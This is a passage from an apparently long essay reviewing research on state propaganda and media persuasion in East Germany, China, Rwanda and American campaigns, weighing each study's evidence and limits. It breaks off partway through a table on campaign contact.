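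Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argued that migration alone could not explain the gap. If the gap came only from who had left, it should have stayed the same for each individual, but many East Germans changed their answers between 1997 and 2002. This argument works well for the part of the gap that disappeared, but much less well for the part that individuals kept after 2002, since a difference left by migration would persist too. Selective migration could also have produced some of the age pattern, because the people old enough to decide for themselves whether to leave before 1961 belonged to the older cohorts, where the gap is widest.

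Becker and colleagues did not recalculate the gap, and only a rough range is possible for the share that survives. Removing the quarter that regional transfers explain leaves 11 to 13 points of the 1997 gap. That is the most the regime could have caused through people's preferences, because the older differences and the migration both inflate the figure. The lower estimate, roughly 1.5 to 4.5 points, covers only the views that individuals gave up within five years of living under the new system. Even this estimate assumes that the upheaval of the 1990s did not create the views that people then abandoned. The regime's average effect in 1997 was therefore probably between a few points and a dozen.

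Becker and colleagues have little doubt that the regime had some lasting effect on political preferences. They place more trust in comparisons among East Germans who experienced the regime differently, because these do not assume that East and West were alike to begin with.

### West German television

One such comparison concerns West German television. By the 1980s, 85 to 90 percent of East Germans watched it regularly. It reported critically on East German politics and showed them a much richer society, and scholars widely assumed that this had weakened the regime. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) could test that assumption in *Opium for the Masses* because hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east.

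Kern and Hainmueller used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly in their teens and twenties, which an East German youth research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. In the Dresden district, 64 percent never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the seven other districts. They compared Dresden with the other districts and scaled the result by the difference in viewing. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch.

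West German television increased support for the East German regime. Respondents rated on a four-point scale how far they agreed that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, felt closely attached to East Germany and approved of how political power was exercised. Watching raised agreement by about 0.2 to 0.25 points, which the researchers calculated as an increase of 11 to 15 percent.

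Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that East Germans watched West German television mainly for entertainment, which made a dull life with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs more bearable. On a five-point scale, viewers were 0.4 points more satisfied with their leisure options. They also considered whether reports of unemployment and crime had put viewers off capitalism. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could have arisen by chance.

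Applications to emigrate show the same pattern, and they are stronger evidence than survey answers because applicants risked losing their jobs. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of about 7.5 across the eight districts. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception of West German television had more than twice the application rate of counties with full or partial reception. Local officials noticed the connection. After residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and party officials reported that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application. The party leadership legalised most private dishes in August 1988.

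The survey covered only the young, and the main comparison relies on a single district without reception, although an earlier survey gave a similar result for Greifswald, a north-eastern town with poor reception. About 64 percent of respondents said they were convinced Marxist-Leninists less than a year before the regime fell, so some were surely hiding their views, even though the institute used unmarked questionnaires and a sealed urn. This would bias the comparison only if people in Dresden were more or less candid than people elsewhere. Light entertainment also seems unlikely to have convinced anyone of Marxism-Leninism. The answers probably reflect how content people were with their lives, in which case television changed their attitude to the regime but not their values.

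Western news may still have harmed the regime somewhat, since Kern and Hainmueller measured only the net effect. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019) argues that censorship is likely to backfire when foreign media let people recognise false reports. But Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, found no evidence that West German television played an important role in mobilising the 1989 demonstrations.

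### Longer exposure in other countries

If socialist rule changed what people wanted from the state, the effect should appear outside Germany too, and should be larger where people lived under communism longer. In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), Pop-Eleches and Tucker looked for this pattern by comparing citizens of former communist countries with people elsewhere.

People who have lived longer under communism are usually older, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of exposure from those of age. Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2014), in *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes*, explain how to do this. Communist rule began around 1920 in most of the Soviet Union but only in 1945 in the Baltic republics, so people of the same age could have spent very different numbers of years under it. Within a country, people of different ages could also have the same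 exposure. Where communism lasted from 1945 to 1990, people aged 55 and 75 had both lived through all 45 years of it.

Writing for Good Authority, the two political scientists report that each additional year under communism was associated with more support for state welfare and less support for democracy. Economic crises and other conditions in post-communist countries explained much less. In ZOiS's *The effects of living through communism* (2018), an interview about the book, Pop-Eleches says the effects were similar in countries whose economies collapsed in the 1990s and in countries that did relatively well. Surveys begun in 1997 cannot rule out that the German gap is mainly a reaction to the hardships of reunification, but this similarity makes that explanation less likely. The association with years under communism may still reflect other experiences that older people shared, such as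 the war.

Pop-Eleches and Tucker call the result indoctrination, by which they mean any movement towards the regime's views as exposure increases, whether through lessons or daily life. The ages at which exposure mattered help to separate these two sources. Years spent under communism as an adult had a large influence on views of welfare, markets and democracy, which school lessons can't explain. This differs from the Nazi case, where people who had been small children under the regime still showed its effects.

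Gender equality was the exception. Communist governments consistently proclaimed it, yet adults who lived longer under communism supported it less. Only exposure during adolescence increased support. Tucker suggests that these governments came closest to practising equality in schools, while political leadership and family life remained traditional. People seem to have absorbed the official message where it matched their own experience.

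### Official messages and daily life

The German evidence also suggests that the preference for state provision came more from daily life than from propaganda. East Germans were used to a state that guaranteed jobs and kept incomes close together. In 1988, graduates there took home only 15 percent more than blue-collar workers, compared with 70 percent more in West Germany. Forty years of this could make state provision seem normal without any teaching.

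Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln examined belief in one piece of socialist doctrine, that social conditions determine what people can achieve. East Germans were 11 points more likely than West Germans to believe it. But adjusting for this belief only slightly narrowed the East-West gap in support for state provision, so most of the gap must have another source.

The regime's opponents held similar views on welfare. Using a 2018 survey in which East Germans described their lives before reunification, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln identified people who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990. In 1997, these people had favoured state provision significantly more than West Germans did on four of the five questions. Identifying the protesters depended on memories three decades old, and many respondents skipped the 2018 questions, but the result suggests that people could reject the party and keep the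 expectations they had formed under its welfare system.

Propaganda also failed where people's experience contradicted it. The regime praised solidarity, yet in experiments that Becker and colleagues review, students in the eastern city of Magdeburg were less fair and less willing to cooperate than students in Essen, in the west. The difference was as large in 2009 as in 1995. Becker and colleagues also describe a study of the area along the inner German border. People there heard the same official messages as other East Germans, but the regime also moved whole villages by force and checked residents constantly. After reunification, the former ruling party's successor won fewer votes there than elsewhere in the East, even though Communists had done better there before 1933.

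The best evidence that messages had an effect of their own comes from a narrower subject, how people invest. East Germans still invest less in shares than West Germans, and according to a study that Becker and colleagues cite, those who do invest are more likely to choose companies from China, Russia and Vietnam. Few of them can have dealt with such companies under socialism, so the preference most likely comes from what the regime taught them about friendly and hostile countries.

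## New textbooks and uncensored internet in China

Studies of East Germany can rarely separate the effects of what the state taught from the effects of living under it. A reform of Chinese textbooks makes them easier to separate, because students who started high school one year apart studied different books but lived under the same government, often in the same province. A later experiment tested the opposite intervention by giving students in Beijing a way around the state's censorship.

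### What the new textbooks were for

In 2001 China's Ministry of Education wrote that schooling should give students the "correct" values and the right outlook on life and the world. A committee then rewrote the high school politics textbooks. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared the old and new versions, read the official documents behind them, and identified five aims: students should trust the government as one that obeys the law, accept China's form of democracy, prefer a state-guided economy to a free market, feel part of one nation that includes all its ethnic groups, and care about the environment.

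The new textbooks use the word "election" 120 times, up from two in the old ones, and "democracy" 282 times, up from 11, although the text is only about a fifth longer. "Market economy" fell from 208 appearances to 67. The democracy they describe keeps one party in charge. A new section contrasts orderly political participation under the leadership of the Communist Party with the disorder that supposedly follows without it. The economics volume compares state-owned companies to the pillars of a skyscraper and warns that markets left alone cause waste, instability and inequality.

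Students had a strong reason to learn all this because it was material for the *gaokao*, the exam that largely decides who gets into which university.

### Comparing neighbouring year groups

Four provinces introduced the books in 2004, and every other province except Shanghai followed by 2010. In each province, only students entering high school received them. Older students kept the old books and took an exam on the old material, so the switch happened entirely between one year group and the next.

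In spring 2013 the researchers surveyed undergraduates at Peking University, one of the most selective in the country. They received 1,954 complete responses from students who had started high school in 29 provinces between 2006 and 2009. About two thirds had studied the new textbooks.

The estimate takes two steps, which invented figures can illustrate. In a province that switched in 2008, trust in officials averages 3.2 among the 2007 entrants and 3.5 among the 2008 entrants, a rise of 0.3. In provinces where both year groups used the same books, trust rises by 0.1 over the same two years. Subtracting this general rise leaves an effect of 0.2. Cantoni and colleagues made all such comparisons at once with an equation:

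attitude = province average + year-group average + (effect × new textbooks) + individual variation

"New textbooks" equals 1 for students who studied them and 0 for everyone else. The province average accounts for permanent differences between, say, a rich coastal province and a poor inland one. The year-group average accounts for changes that affected students in every province.

Richer provinces tended to switch to the new textbooks first, so the order was not random. This would distort the result only if something else also changed between one year's entrants and the next, in the same provinces and at the same time. Cantoni and colleagues found almost no sign that attitudes were already changing before the books arrived, and adjusting for school spending or changes of provincial leader made little difference. When they applied a stricter test, allowing each province its own trend over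 time, the effect on trust barely changed. But the effect on students' views of China's level of democracy fell by almost half, to a size that could have arisen by chance.

### Which attitudes changed

The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean movement towards the government's view.

| Attitude | Effect | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | Unlikely |
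| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | 0.16 | Unlikely |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | Unlikely |
| Doubts about unrestricted democracy | 0.16 | Possibly |
| Scepticism of free markets | 0.19 | Unlikely |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | 0.06 | Yes |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | 0.07 | Yes |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | Possibly |

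These changes are modest on the original scales. Trust in local government rose by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and students' rating of how democratic China is rose by a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general did not change, so the books had not made students more trusting in general. The evidence is somewhat weaker if the calculation allows for similarities among students from the same province, and the results for trust and markets then narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

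The new books raised the share of students who did not always prefer a market economy by 8.7 percentage points. Without the books, about 64 percent would have held this view, which left 36 percent to persuade. Dividing 8.7 by 36 gives a persuasion rate of 24 percent. The median rate across all the questions was 8 percent. The researchers' VoxEU article about an earlier version of the study gave a persuasion rate of around 20 percent. It also reported that the new books moved students' views of Chinese democracy by about 25 percent of a standard deviation, while having parents in the Communist Party was associated with a difference of 10 percent.

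These figures measure the difference in effect between two sets of state textbooks. They don't measure the effect of political education as a whole on Chinese students, which could be much larger.

Some of the change was probably in what students knew rather than what they valued. Students who had used the new books were 8 percentage points more likely to know that villagers elect their village heads, and someone who learns this may reasonably rate China as more democratic without wanting anything different from a government. The doubts about ordinary people's judgement are closer to a value. Students with the new books were more inclined to think that ordinary people can't tell who would make a better village head, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, but the result for the wider set of questions on this theme was less certain.

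The environmental message failed and, if anything, backfired. Students who used the new books were about three percentage points less likely to accept higher taxes or give part of their income for environmental protection, to name it as the country's main goal, or to put it ahead of economic growth. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as conflicting with growth, another government priority, and that the books gave the subject little space. The books use the term "environmental protection" only four times.

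Students became slightly more willing to marry someone from another ethnic group and slightly less trusting of minorities, but both changes could be due to chance. Lack of textbook coverage cannot explain this result, because the term for the Chinese nation as a single ethnic group appeared 100 times in the new textbooks, up from once in the old ones. Many students already held the approved view, including 85 percent who could imagine marrying someone from another group, which left less room for change.

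Evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who had the new books were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have ever invested in stocks, which fits their greater scepticism of markets. Voting, joining political groups and working with minority classmates did not clearly change, though the youngest students had hardly had a chance to vote. In a separate survey of Chinese adults, people who trusted local officials more were less likely to protest or refuse to pay taxes. From this, the researchers calculated that the new books would make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to do either. Their estimate assumes that trust itself causes the difference, but the survey shows only a correlation.

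Students might have learned what to say without believing it, but they answered privately online, and no exam had tested how far they trusted the police. Their answers also varied widely. The most common rating of local government was 3 out of 5 under both curricula, while the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points under the new one. If students were reciting an approved answer, more of them should have chosen 5. But the researchers acknowledge that a curriculum can change which opinions people consider acceptable to express, and their survey could not fully separate this from a change in private views.

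### Free access to blocked websites

China blocks foreign websites with a system called the Great Firewall. When Chen and Yang ran the experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the firewall blocked nine of the world's 20 most popular news sites. Tools for bypassing it were cheap, and no law explicitly regulated their use, yet only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly bought one. Chen and Yang tested whether the firewall or a lack of interest was keeping people from foreign news.

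The researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015, set aside 331 who already used a tool to bypass censorship, and randomly assigned the rest to four groups. One group of 313 received a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool. Another 650 students received the subscription and four months of encouragement to read foreign news. To test whether encouragement alone changed students' answers, the researchers gave 328 the encouragement without the subscription. The remaining 185 received neither.

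The encouragement began with two months of newsletters describing blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese outlets. Four quizzes followed over the next two months, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

Only 55 percent of students given free access and nothing else ever activated the tool. The researchers also gave some students a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86 percent of those students activated it within a week. Students who regularly used the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly for things such as search, social media and entertainment. Fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news. East Germans also watched West German television mainly for entertainment, though in Beijing free access did not make students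 more content with the government.

| | Free access only | Free access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the tool | 55% | 68% |
| Minutes a week on the *New York Times*, after encouragement ended | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Effect on knowledge | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Effect on economic beliefs | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Effect on political attitudes | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Effect on actual and planned behaviour | 0.18 | 0.33 |

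The effects are in standard deviations, relative to students who received neither the tool nor the encouragement. The four effects of free access alone are small enough that they could be due to chance, but access with encouragement had clear effects on every measure.

### What readers of foreign news came to think

At the final survey in April 2017, students in the encouraged group trusted the central government 1.6 points less on a scale from 0 to 10, a fall of about a fifth. They were also 1.3 points less satisfied with its handling of both the economy and politics, and more likely to want fundamental changes to the economic and political systems. They attached more importance to living in a democracy, which is closer to a value than to an opinion of a government's performance. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21 percent, but they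 were no more likely to take part in protests or vote in local elections.

They became more pessimistic about the economy, though not always more accurate. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 percent in 2017, about 0.9 percentage points less than other students did. They predicted the Shanghai stock index would fall to about 3,046, but it ended the year at 3,307.

These are large effects for under four minutes of reading a week. Students may also have learned from other sites, since they spent more time on Wikipedia too, and the researchers could not see what they read on Twitter or Facebook. The period was also unusually eventful. Students spent more than twice as long as usual on the *New York Times* in the week that the Panama Papers, a leak about the offshore wealth of politicians and their families, became news. The effect of 0.85 standard deviations can sound more dramatic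 than the change of 1.6 points in trust because it comes from an index that combines many questions, which picks up a consistent shift more clearly than any single answer does.

Chen and Yang report a median persuasion rate of 45 percent, far above the rate for the textbooks, but the two rates are hard to compare. They count people as reached if they used the tool on more than 40 days, whether or not they read any news. This is a poor measure of exposure to foreign news, because 40 percent of the students given only free access also met it, and their attitudes hardly changed.

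At the start, the researchers tested for self-censorship with a list experiment, which hides individual answers. An estimated 69.7 percent of students did not completely trust the central government, compared with 68.9 percent when asked directly. Fear therefore seems to have had little influence on answers to this question, which is also slightly reassuring about the textbook survey of similar students. But the test took place before anyone received the tool, so it can't show whether the encouraged students later gave answers they thought the researchers wanted. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because encouragement without access changed almost nothing, and students lowered their forecasts of Chinese growth even though they were paid for accurate ones.

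Students who were more favourable to the government at the start changed more than its critics did, whereas Nazi radio worked best on people already inclined to agree. The government's supporters may have changed more partly because they had further to move. Chen and Yang also could not rule out a brief backlash before their first follow-up.

### Access and attention

The Chinese state could require students to use its textbooks whether or not they were interested. About 94 percent of those surveyed could pick out the cover of the politics textbook they had used years before. Compulsory lessons on any subject, from national politics to gender equality, have this advantage. Foreign newspapers had to compete with everything else online, and students who merely had access spent about four seconds a day on the *New York Times*.

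Differences among the textbook students also suggest that attention matters. All of them were tested on the politics material, but the results counted heavily towards university admission for students in the humanities track and much less for those in the science track. The new books made humanities students 21 percentage points more sceptical of markets and science students only 4 points. Effects on trust and on views of Chinese democracy were also larger among humanities students. The groups were small and students chose their own track, so this evidence is only suggestive.

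Yang told the American Economic Association that censorship also depends on demand for information, and that "we need to tell people where to look", but his own experiment suggests that telling them is not enough. Students did not read more during the two months of newsletters, which named the sites and explained what they offered. They read more when the paid quizzes began, and kept reading without payment. By the final survey, the encouraged students trusted foreign news outlets more and were willing to pay about a third more for uncensored access than before. Chen and Yang think that students had underestimated how much they would learn, though habit could also explain the continued reading. The newsletters may have helped prepare students for the quizzes, which always came later.

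Information spread slowly from the students who had it. If a student learned of a censored event from foreign news, a roommate became roughly 12 percentage points more likely to know about it. In a companion paper, Chen and Yang found that informed students wrongly assumed that others knew as much as they did, which gave them little reason to bring the subject up. In a simulation based on these results, giving every student free access would raise the share who could correctly answer a question about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement would raise the share to 98 percent if the government did not respond with a crackdown.

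A persuader who can't compel attention therefore has to pay for it or earn it, and so do AI systems whose users choose whether to talk to them. The price here was low, at most $10 in quiz prizes per student, but the students had already agreed to take part in a paid study.

### Elite students and the length of follow-up

Both studies relied on some of China's most successful students, which could bias the results in either direction. Such students learn textbooks thoroughly, so the curriculum could affect them more than it affects other students. But Peking University is known for its critical students, who might resist official messages more than others. In the internet experiment, effects were larger among students from poorer families and those whose parents were not in the Communist Party. This suggests that foreign news could have a greater effect on less privileged people who read it,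 but they might be even less likely than these students to read it.

Only 18.6 percent of Peking University's undergraduates completed the textbook survey. In 2014 the researchers returned with a paper version and persuaded 347 students who had not taken part to answer it. The new estimates pointed in the same direction as the original ones on eight of 12 measures, including trust in officials and scepticism of markets, but in the opposite direction on doubts about ordinary people's judgement. With so few respondents, the new estimates are all too imprecise to confirm or undermine the main results. The internet experiment lost 24 percent of its participants by the final survey, but the losses were similar across groups, and allowing for them hardly changes the estimated effect on political attitudes.

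Cantoni and colleagues found the textbook effects in students who had left high school one to four years earlier, and the effects did not depend on the youngest respondents, whose lessons were most recent. But the students still lived under the government that had written the books, and its media continued to support much the same views.

Chen and Yang's final survey took place 13 months after the last quiz, but the free subscriptions had expired shortly before it. The changes in attitude therefore lasted while students could still read foreign news. About 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew the subscription. No later survey appears to have followed up those who did not, so it is unknown whether their views moved back once the Great Firewall again blocked their access.

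## Hate radio and reconciliation drama in Rwanda

In 1994 a Rwandan radio station urged the Hutu majority to kill the Tutsi minority. Ten years later a non-governmental organisation was broadcasting a drama about reconciliation, and the new government was using state radio to promote a single Rwandan identity. Researchers have estimated the effects of all three. They mostly recorded what people did or thought acceptable, whereas the Chinese studies relied mainly on students' stated opinions. People can change how they act and what they think is acceptable without changing their values.

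### RTLM and the genocide

Hutu hardliners founded the station RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines) in 1993, and its music, phone-ins and gossip soon made it the most popular in the country. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Extremists seized the government, and over about a hundred days soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. RTLM's presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged their extermination and made clear that the authorities would not punish anyone for taking part.

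To estimate how much of the violence RTLM caused, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, relied on the fact that hills blocked the station's signal in many villages. He used software to predict what share of each village could receive the signal from RTLM's two transmitters. Across 1,065 villages, he compared those in the same commune, a larger administrative unit, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mainly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by individuals.

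Villages with full reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than villages with none. Most villages had little or no reception, so the national effect is much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 percent of the total, to the station. His estimate is 29 percent for militia violence and 6.5 percent for violence by individuals.

Most of the effect on militias came from spillover between villages. Militia violence was higher in villages where more people in other villages up to 10 kilometres away could receive RTLM, even if the village itself had no signal. Spillover accounts for about 16,000 of the estimated 22,000 people who took part in militia violence because of the broadcasts. Violence by individuals did not spill over. Listeners probably recruited others in person, and killers interviewed later described militia reinforcements arriving from neighbouring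 hills to lead the larger attacks.

Two checks support the estimate. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no clear effect on prosecutions. In a household survey from 1999 and 2000, women in places with better RTLM reception had lost more children. The difference was mainly in deaths of sons, which is consistent with the killers particularly targeting males.

None of this shows what the participants believed. A listener could have joined the killing because he had come to hate Tutsis, but the broadcasts also gave him practical reasons. He learned that he could loot his neighbours' cattle and roofing without punishment, and that the militias would treat a Hutu who refused to help as an accomplice of the enemy. The militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed them. The Rwandan data contain no pattern comparable to the backlash among some listeners in Nazi Germany,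 which suggested that radio had changed opinions there.

### How far to trust the estimate

Popular accounts had given RTLM a much larger role. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared the influence of radio there to the voice of God. The political scientist Scott Straus challenged this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). In a condensed version of that article, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that violence began early in many areas that the station probably did not reach. Most of the killing also took place before early May, while the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. But he had transcripts of only 34 broadcasts, and only four definitely came from the worst month, so there is very little evidence of what the station broadcast early on.

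His survey of 210 convicted perpetrators is more informative. None named radio as the main reason they had taken part. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. Eighty-five percent said no when asked directly whether radio had led them to join the attacks. Convicts have a motive to shift blame, and radio would have been a convenient excuse, so these denials deserve some weight.

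The two researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Straus's interviews to support his own account, in which radio won over a few people who then recruited the rest. Of the people Straus interviewed, 15 percent said radio had led them to take part, close to Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent, and this group was more likely to have been leaders. Straus's later chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), still describes the effects as marginal and conditional. He also argues that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), commenting on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, noted that such an estimate cannot disprove this.

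Yanagizawa-Drott's reception map depends on the power of the transmitters, and sources disagree about it. A technician told the international tribunal that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott used a government agency's figures, which put the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, the map is wrong for part of the country.

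Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that reception is a poor measure of listening. The 1991 census found radios in 34 percent of households, whereas the signal data imply that only about 20 percent of people had reception. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying radios to work in the fields, and many Rwandan fields lie on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. Some people heard the messages second-hand. One militia member spent his mornings listening to RTLM on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

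This objection doesn't necessarily lower the estimate. If people in villages without reception also heard the broadcasts, comparing those villages with others would understate the station's effect. The comparison would overstate the effect only if the errors in measuring exposure were related to violence. Danning suggests that the terrain may have influenced both the predicted signal and where families lived, but he does not show that this biased the estimate upward.

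He also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to some of the villages and used it to predict which of two other villages had more participants. It was right 64.4 percent of the time with RTLM reception included and 64.5 percent without it. The result should reduce confidence in the estimate somewhat, but even if RTLM did cause a tenth of participation, including reception might improve such predictions very little. The test also covered only each village's own reception, whereas most of the effect on militias came from neighbouring villages.

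Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect. Yanagizawa-Drott does not appear to have published a reply. The exact 10 percent figure is doubtful, but the evidence as a whole suggests RTLM brought a minority of participants into the genocide, mostly indirectly, through other people.

### A drama about reconciliation

In 2004 the organisation LaBenevolencija launched *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera about two neighbouring communities. A land shortage and government favouritism turn them against each other, and one attacks the other. A young couple from opposite sides then defy their leaders and start a peace movement. The scriptwriters never mentioned Hutus or Tutsis, because the government would have censored it.

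In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested the drama in a randomized experiment with 480 adults in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Every month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group, and people listened together over drinks, as they often do in Rwanda. Because *New Dawn* was also on national radio, Paluck asked the groups hearing the health program not to listen to it and promised them recordings at the end of the study.

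She then asked participants how much they agreed with a series of statements, some of which she classed as personal beliefs and others as social norms.

| Statement, in brief | Paluck's category | Effect of *New Dawn* on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | None detectable |
| Bystanders share responsibility for evil acts | Belief | None detectable |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | None detectable |
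| People can recover from trauma | Belief | Lower |
| I advise my children to marry within our group | Norm | Lower |
| It is naive to trust | Norm | Lower |
| We should keep quiet when we disagree | Norm | Lower |
| I should never talk about painful experiences | Norm | Lower |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | None detectable |

The largest changes concerned marriage and dissent. For someone with a 50 percent chance of advising their children to marry within the group, a year of *New Dawn* would have lowered that chance to about 40 percent. None of the seven beliefs about violence, intermarriage and trauma moved clearly in the intended direction. Paluck suggests that people resisted messages about matters they knew from experience. Many said the genocide had taken them by surprise, although the programme taught that violence builds up gradually.

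Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived norms and behaviour but did little to change personal beliefs. The wording of the questions makes this less clear. Of the norm statements, only the one about mistrust in the community is plainly about other people's conduct or views, and agreement with it did not change. What people would advise their own children sounds more like a personal attitude. The belief questions mostly concern the causes of violence and the nature of trauma, so a person's values could change without affecting the answers. The study shows that listeners became more willing to endorse certain kinds of conduct, but not whether their private values changed.

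Other evidence does point to norms. In group discussions, *New Dawn* listeners more often said that a mixed marriage sets an example for families and neighbours (27 percent of comments, compared with 6 percent in the health groups).

Behaviour changed too. At a farewell party, a research assistant gave each community a portable stereo and recordings of the programme, and two researchers discreetly noted how people decided to share them. The health groups typically agreed at once to hand everything to the local authority. In the *New Dawn* groups, someone usually objected and proposed that the group manage the stereo instead. Across six communities of each kind, the researchers counted seven dissenting opinions in the *New Dawn* groups and one in the health groups. Participants thought the study was over, so they had less reason to act for the researchers' benefit.

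These are small numbers from a single meeting, and the participants had spent a year listening together. Someone listening alone would not have seen how neighbours reacted. Paluck measured the outcomes at the end of that year and left open whether the new norms would last.

### Government radio and ethnic identity

The Tutsi-led government that took power after the genocide has pursued reconciliation by persuasion and force. It rewrote textbooks, required people from all groups to do monthly community work together, and made it a crime to express "genocide ideology", which the law defines very loosely. It also banned the mention of ethnicity in public discourse. The official commemoration each year is an important exception, and Baldwin's *Constructing identity through commemoration* describes how it brings ethnic identity back into public discussion. Critics say Rwandans have learned to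 act reconciled because informants are watching.

In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) looked for the effect of the state's broadcasts by comparing villages that could receive Radio Rwanda with villages where, again, hills blocked the signal. Everyone lived under the same laws, so the comparison mainly isolates radio. In 2013 and 2014 they studied 438 farmers in 52 villages. They could not ask about ethnicity, so they classed as Tutsi anyone eligible for a genocide survivors' fund that excludes Hutus.

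A memory test measured how salient ethnicity was. Participants saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and heard a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. They then matched the statements to the faces. Someone who mentally sorts people by ethnicity tends to confuse one Tutsi with another. With random guessing, about 42 percent of errors would be within the same ethnic group. The average was 86 percent, so ethnicity was still highly salient two decades after the genocide.

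Radio Rwanda reception lowered this share by an estimated 10 to 13 percentage points. But the average in villages without reception was 85.5 percent, almost the same as the overall average. So the gap appears only after the researchers adjust for differences such as district, distance from transmitters and past reception of RTLM.

In another test, participants chose partners for a cooperative task from strangers in the room. Those from villages with reception were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other ethnic group. In a trust game, each player received 600 francs, about a day's wage, and decided how much to pass to a partner. The researchers doubled the amount passed, and the partner decided how much to return. When offers were private, people from villages with reception offered partners from the other group 47 percent more than people from villages without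 it did. Offers within the same group did not differ.

To test whether people were only pretending to be reconciled, the researchers had some participants' decisions written on a poster for everyone to see. Offers were more than 25 percent higher in public than in private in villages without reception, as the critics would expect, but about the same in villages with it. If the broadcasts had only taught people what to display, they should have raised public offers more than private ones.

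This is the best evidence from the Rwandan studies that private views changed, but only 242 people played the private game, some with partners from their own group, and a member of the research team still knew what they had offered. Trust in the other group is also an attitude rather than a value. Still, if people sort others less by ethnicity, and also choose partners and risk money differently, the change probably goes beyond any single opinion. They may also give ethnic loyalty less weight in deciding how to treat people, which would be a change in values.

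RTLM's effect on the genocide is evidence about behaviour during a hundred days of war and terror. *New Dawn* had changed what listeners endorsed and did by the end of one year. When Blouin and Mukand tested Radio Rwanda's audience, the station had promoted the new identity for about a decade and was still doing so, under a government that punished dissent. Their results therefore cannot show whether the change would outlast the broadcasts.

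## Partisan television and election campaigns

American voters can change the channel, and each party's messages compete with the other's, whereas Rwandans who heard RTLM or Radio Rwanda had few other stations. The evidence about persuasion in American campaigns is unusually good because many campaigns have let researchers choose at random which voters to contact. Most of these studies measure votes or opinions of candidates, not values.

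### Campaign contact

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine studies of their own. The experiments tested letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and some advertising in American elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. From the earlier studies alone, they estimated that contact in the two months before election day wins over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. When they added their own studies, the estimated effect of personal contact on the vote was 0.58 percentage points (confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66).

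Opponents' replies can't explain this result, because the experiments compared individual voters and opponents had no way of knowing which ones to target. Poor canvassing is also an unlikely explanation, since the organisation that carried out the new studies raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary.

Kalla and Broockman think party labels make voters harder to persuade. In a primary, all the candidates belong to one party, and a ballot measure has no party label, so voters are more open to argument. The earlier experiments show clear effects in both. In a general election, most voters already agree with their party on the issues they care about, and by the last weeks they have heard most of what a canvasser could tell them.

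Contact long before a general election does have an effect, but it fades. In four studies, researchers measured the effect of early contact twice, and in three of them they could also see what the same kind of contact did later in the campaign:

| Effect on support, in percentage points | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
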